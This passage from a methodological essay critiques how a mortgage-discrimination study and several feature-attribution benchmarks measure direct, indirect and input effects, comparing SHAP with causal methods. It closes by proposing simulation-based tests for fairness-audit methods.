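Rajamanickam claims that the interventional effects can be computed even when hidden factors affect both finances and denials. The study's own causal graph contains such factors, including inherited wealth and neighborhood disinvestment. But the first step of the proof asserts that

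E[Y(a, m) | W = w] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, W = w]

where Y is denial, A is race, M is finances and W is the neighborhood. The left side is the denial rate if everyone in neighborhood w had race a and finances m. The right side is the denial rate among the people who actually have them. The two are equal if applicants with those finances are otherwise similar to their neighbors. A hidden factor that affects both finances and denials generally makes them differ, and the proof's assumptions do not exclude one.

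The loan officer described earlier, who judges applicants only by hidden ambition that also affects their hours, is a counterexample that meets all of the proof's assumptions. If everyone had S = 1 and long hours, he would approve 50% of them, but he approves 71% of the people who actually have S = 1 and long hours. The formula therefore gives a direct effect of sex where there is none.

The claim about a lower bound also fails. Suppose half of the applicants would have high debts even if they were white, but lenders never refuse them, perhaps because they have wealthy guarantors. The other half would have low debts if they were white, and lenders refuse them only if they are Black and have high debts. The natural direct effect is 0, because it sets each applicant's debts to what they would be if the applicant were white, which gives everyone in the second half low debts. The interventional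 direct effect draws debts at random, so half of the second half, or a quarter of all applicants, get high debts and would be refused if Black. This effect is therefore 25 points. The supposed lower bound is well above the natural direct effect, even though higher debts never help anyone in this example.

The estimates could still be roughly right if the recorded finances captured nearly everything lenders considered. Credit scores are therefore crucial, but the public mortgage files evidently lack them, since Rajamanickam had to infer them. Rajamanickam inferred approved applicants' scores from the interest rates on their loans, and denied applicants' scores from the lenders' stated reasons for denial.

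Rajamanickam treats the inaccuracy of the inferred credit scores as ordinary measurement error that probably makes the indirect effect look too small. But ordinary measurement error is unrelated to the outcome, while these scores are inferred from the lender's own decisions. If a lender charged Black borrowers higher rates than white borrowers with the same credit history, the inferred scores would make the Black borrowers look less creditworthy. The analysis would then count some direct discrimination as an indirect effect. Credit scores account for 1.6 of the 6.1 indirect points.

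The comparison with SHAP is also weak. The interval for the direct effect, 0.1 to 3.6, includes SHAP's 0.8. Rajamanickam says SHAP's figure is lower because SHAP assigns the indirect effect to the financial features. That explains why SHAP's figure is far below the total effect of 7.9, but not why it is below the direct effect, which excludes any effect through finances.

Rajamanickam also does not say how SHAP's values were averaged, which makes a big difference. Suppose a model adds d points to the denial probability of every Black applicant. Black applicants make up 7.5% of the file, so the marginal SHAP value of race is 0.925d for them and −0.075d for white applicants. If 0.8 is the average for Black applicants, d is about 0.9. If 0.8 is the average absolute value over the whole file, as in a typical SHAP chart, d is about 5.7, three times the causal estimate.

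Differences in finances plausibly account for much of the denial gap, since the Black applicants had an average income of $144,000 and the white applicants $205,000. But the study does not establish how much of the gap is due to finances, or that SHAP understates direct discrimination.

### The definition of truth decides the winner

If the right answer is the total effect, marginal SHAP will be wrong whenever an attribute acts through other features, because it does not measure indirect effects. A method that computes the total effect will be wrong in the same cases if the right answer is the direct effect. The table below scores two methods on classifiers A, B and C. The first takes the difference between the sexes in marginal SHAP values for sex, and the second is a causal method that computes the total effect and always assumes the effect graph.

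| Right answer | Average error of SHAP | Average error of the causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | 0 | 0.21 |
| Total effect, when sex affects hours | 0.21 | 0 |
| Total effect, when only recruitment links sex and hours | 0 | 0.21 |

Each method gives the same answers in every row, and only the standard for judging them changes. In the last row, the causal method does worse than the other method even on the question it is designed to answer, because it assumes the wrong graph. A test that gives the causal method the true graph, as tests on simulated data usually do, doesn't measure the risk of this error.

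A benchmark in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (October 2026) shows the same reversal on real data. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues propose a causal version of integrated gradients, a method that attributes a neural network's output to its features by following how the output changes along a path from a baseline to the actual input. They first simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and compared each method's ranking with the true effect of intervening on a single feature. For features with no causes in the graph, the correlation was nearly perfect for their method, almost as high for causal Shapley values, and much lower for ordinary integrated gradients.

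Michiels and colleagues then trained a network to recognize blood cells that had received interferon, a protein involved in immune responses. Their causal method was the best at finding which regulators (genes that control other genes) respond to the treatment. But when they looked for genes whose own activity differed between treated and untreated cells, the ranking of methods reversed. Ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, got 94–100% of their top ten genes right, compared with 34–52% for the causal method. Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging a model's own behavior, which is close to what an auditor does when measuring input influence.

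The correct attributions are rarely known for real data about people, so researchers often compare their results with earlier publications. The LEWIS and CAFÉ papers do this for the Adult data and reach incompatible conclusions, although Sainyam Galhotra co-wrote both.

| | LEWIS paper | CAFÉ paper |
|---|---|---|
| Most important features, according to earlier work | Occupation, education, marital status | Education, sex, age |
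| Criticism of SHAP | Ranks age too high | Ranks marital status too high |
| Permutation importance | Agrees with earlier work | Ranks marital status too high |

Each paper counts SHAP as wrong when it disagrees with that paper's list. At least one list must be a poor standard, and both might be. Earlier work on Adult is mostly about what predicts or causes income, while an attribution method has to describe a particular classifier. In the LEWIS experiments, for example, a neural network disagreed with the random forest on more than 20% of the test cases, and the network's most important features were different.

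### Tests that supply their own answers

Some tests define the correct answer using the method being tested or something very similar. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that resets an applicant's protected attributes to those of the privileged group, leaves the other features alone, and measures the change in score. On the Adult dataset, the size of this change identified biased decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group. But the paper counts a decision as biased if the same reset would change it. The score change and the correct answer are therefore calculated from the same two scores, so the result mainly shows that large changes in score cross the decision threshold more often than small ones.

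In a side experiment, Barach found that the share of a person's total attribution that came from protected features identified affected decisions with an AUC of 0.265, worse than chance. This share ignores how close the person is to the threshold. For an auditor who wants to find affected decisions, rerunning the decisions is therefore better than ranking people by attribution.

Ng and colleagues' tests of Causal SHAP have a similar problem. For their simulated data, they ran ordinary SHAP on only the features that directly influence the outcome and that no other feature influences, then used the result as the ground truth. Applied to the effect graph, this rule would exclude hours, the feature with the most weight in all three classifiers, because sex influences hours.

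*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) tests DAG-SHAP on four simulated features. The correct attributions come from splitting features in the causal graph into several nodes. DAG-SHAP matched them closely, while the method listed as "Causal" had 8.6 times DAG-SHAP's error. So a causal method can also do much worse than a competing method when the correct attributions are defined by the competing method's own construction.

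Software testing researchers often count how many examples of discrimination a method finds. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) used causal analysis to choose a feature closely related to the sensitive attribute, then searched for pairs of people who differ in both and get different predictions. This did significantly better than choosing the feature by correlation in 64% of 1,296 combinations of dataset, model, search method and metric. The usual definition of discrimination is narrower and requires a pair to differ only in the sensitive attribute. Under the wider definition, A, which ignores sex, discriminates by sex whenever two people differ in both sex and hours and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The result is therefore evidence that causal analysis can help find such pairs, but not that it measures the influence of sex more accurately.

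An auditor can also mistake a disagreement between two measures for an error in one of them. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a SHAP importance of 0.010 for race in a neural network trained on Adult, although one racial group received favorable predictions at 56% of another's rate. Race may influence the predictions through proxies, as the paper suggests, but A shows the same combination of low importance and unequal prediction rates in the recruitment graph, where sex has no effect on any other variable.

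### A fairer test

A fair test would score each method on the question it is meant to answer and include cases where the method should have no advantage. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) does both. It proposes a score that divides the combined effect of several interventions among them. In simulations with three interventions and known effects, the score's average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for measuring each intervention separately. In theory, the score should do better only when the interventions interact. In separate simulations, the reduction in error was 0.091 with strong interactions, 0.066 with weaker ones, and practically zero (−0.003) with none.

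Georgiades and Varnava also compared their approach with SHAP on two real datasets. One came from an experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th as a predictor of how long people stayed unemployed, but second among the features that explained differences in the bonus's effect. Georgiades and Varnava treat the two rankings as answers to different questions and don't count the difference as a SHAP error.

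A test of audit methods could follow the same approach. The researcher simulates people from a known causal graph, applies classifiers with known formulas, and calculates the right answer for each method. Take the earlier example in which the lender records two recruitment channels and sex causes half of the difference in hours. For C, whose score is 0.4 − 0.2S + 0.5H, the answers are:

| What the method measures | Right answer for sex in C |
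|---|---|
| Group gap | 0 |
| Change in score when only the sex entry changes | −0.20 |
| Marginal SHAP, for a person with S = 1 | −0.10 |
| Permutation importance, if C is calibrated | 0.02 |
| Total effect | −0.10 |
| Indirect effect | +0.10 |

All six answers are correct for the same classifier and the same people, so a test should score each method against the answer it is meant to estimate, not against the answer in another row.

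The test should include classifiers that ignore sex, to measure false alarms, and a version of the data in which sex does not affect hours. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) includes a useful control of this kind, in which the data are biased but learning the bias would not help the model predict the outcome. The test should also include classifiers that penalize one sex without improving accuracy, and record that permutation importance can miss this penalty even when it correctly measures how much accuracy depends on sex.

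The tests should then run each causal method with some wrong graphs as well as the right one. In the example above, an auditor who ignored the recruitment channels and treated hours as a mediator would report a total effect of 0 instead of −0.10, and an indirect effect of +0.20 instead of +0.10. The results should give errors in score points, because a ranking can stay the same while an effect disappears. They should also show how the errors grow with stronger correlations between features, smaller samples and hidden confounders.

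Researchers can use existing tools to generate the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes Bias on Demand, a framework for generating synthetic data with chosen biases. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan application process for two demographic groups and lets the user control the bias. Researchers would still have to calculate the direct and indirect effects on each classifier, because a known bias in the data does not determine how much of it a classifier picks up.

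An auditor can run a smaller version of this test on the lender's data before auditing the real classifier. The auditor keeps the real rows but replaces the classifier with a formula that subtracts, say, 0.05 from women's scores, and then with one that ignores sex. A method for measuring input influence should find an effect of about 0.05 for the first formula and 0 for the second. If it doesn't, perhaps because some columns almost determine sex, there is little reason to trust its result for the lender's classifier.

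To test an estimate of an indirect effect, the auditor also has to replace the real mediators with values simulated from known equations, because nobody knows the true effect of sex on the real ones. The equations are chosen so that the simulated columns resemble the real ones. This test checks the calculations and whether the sample is large enough, but it doesn't check the causal graph, because the auditor wrote the equations.
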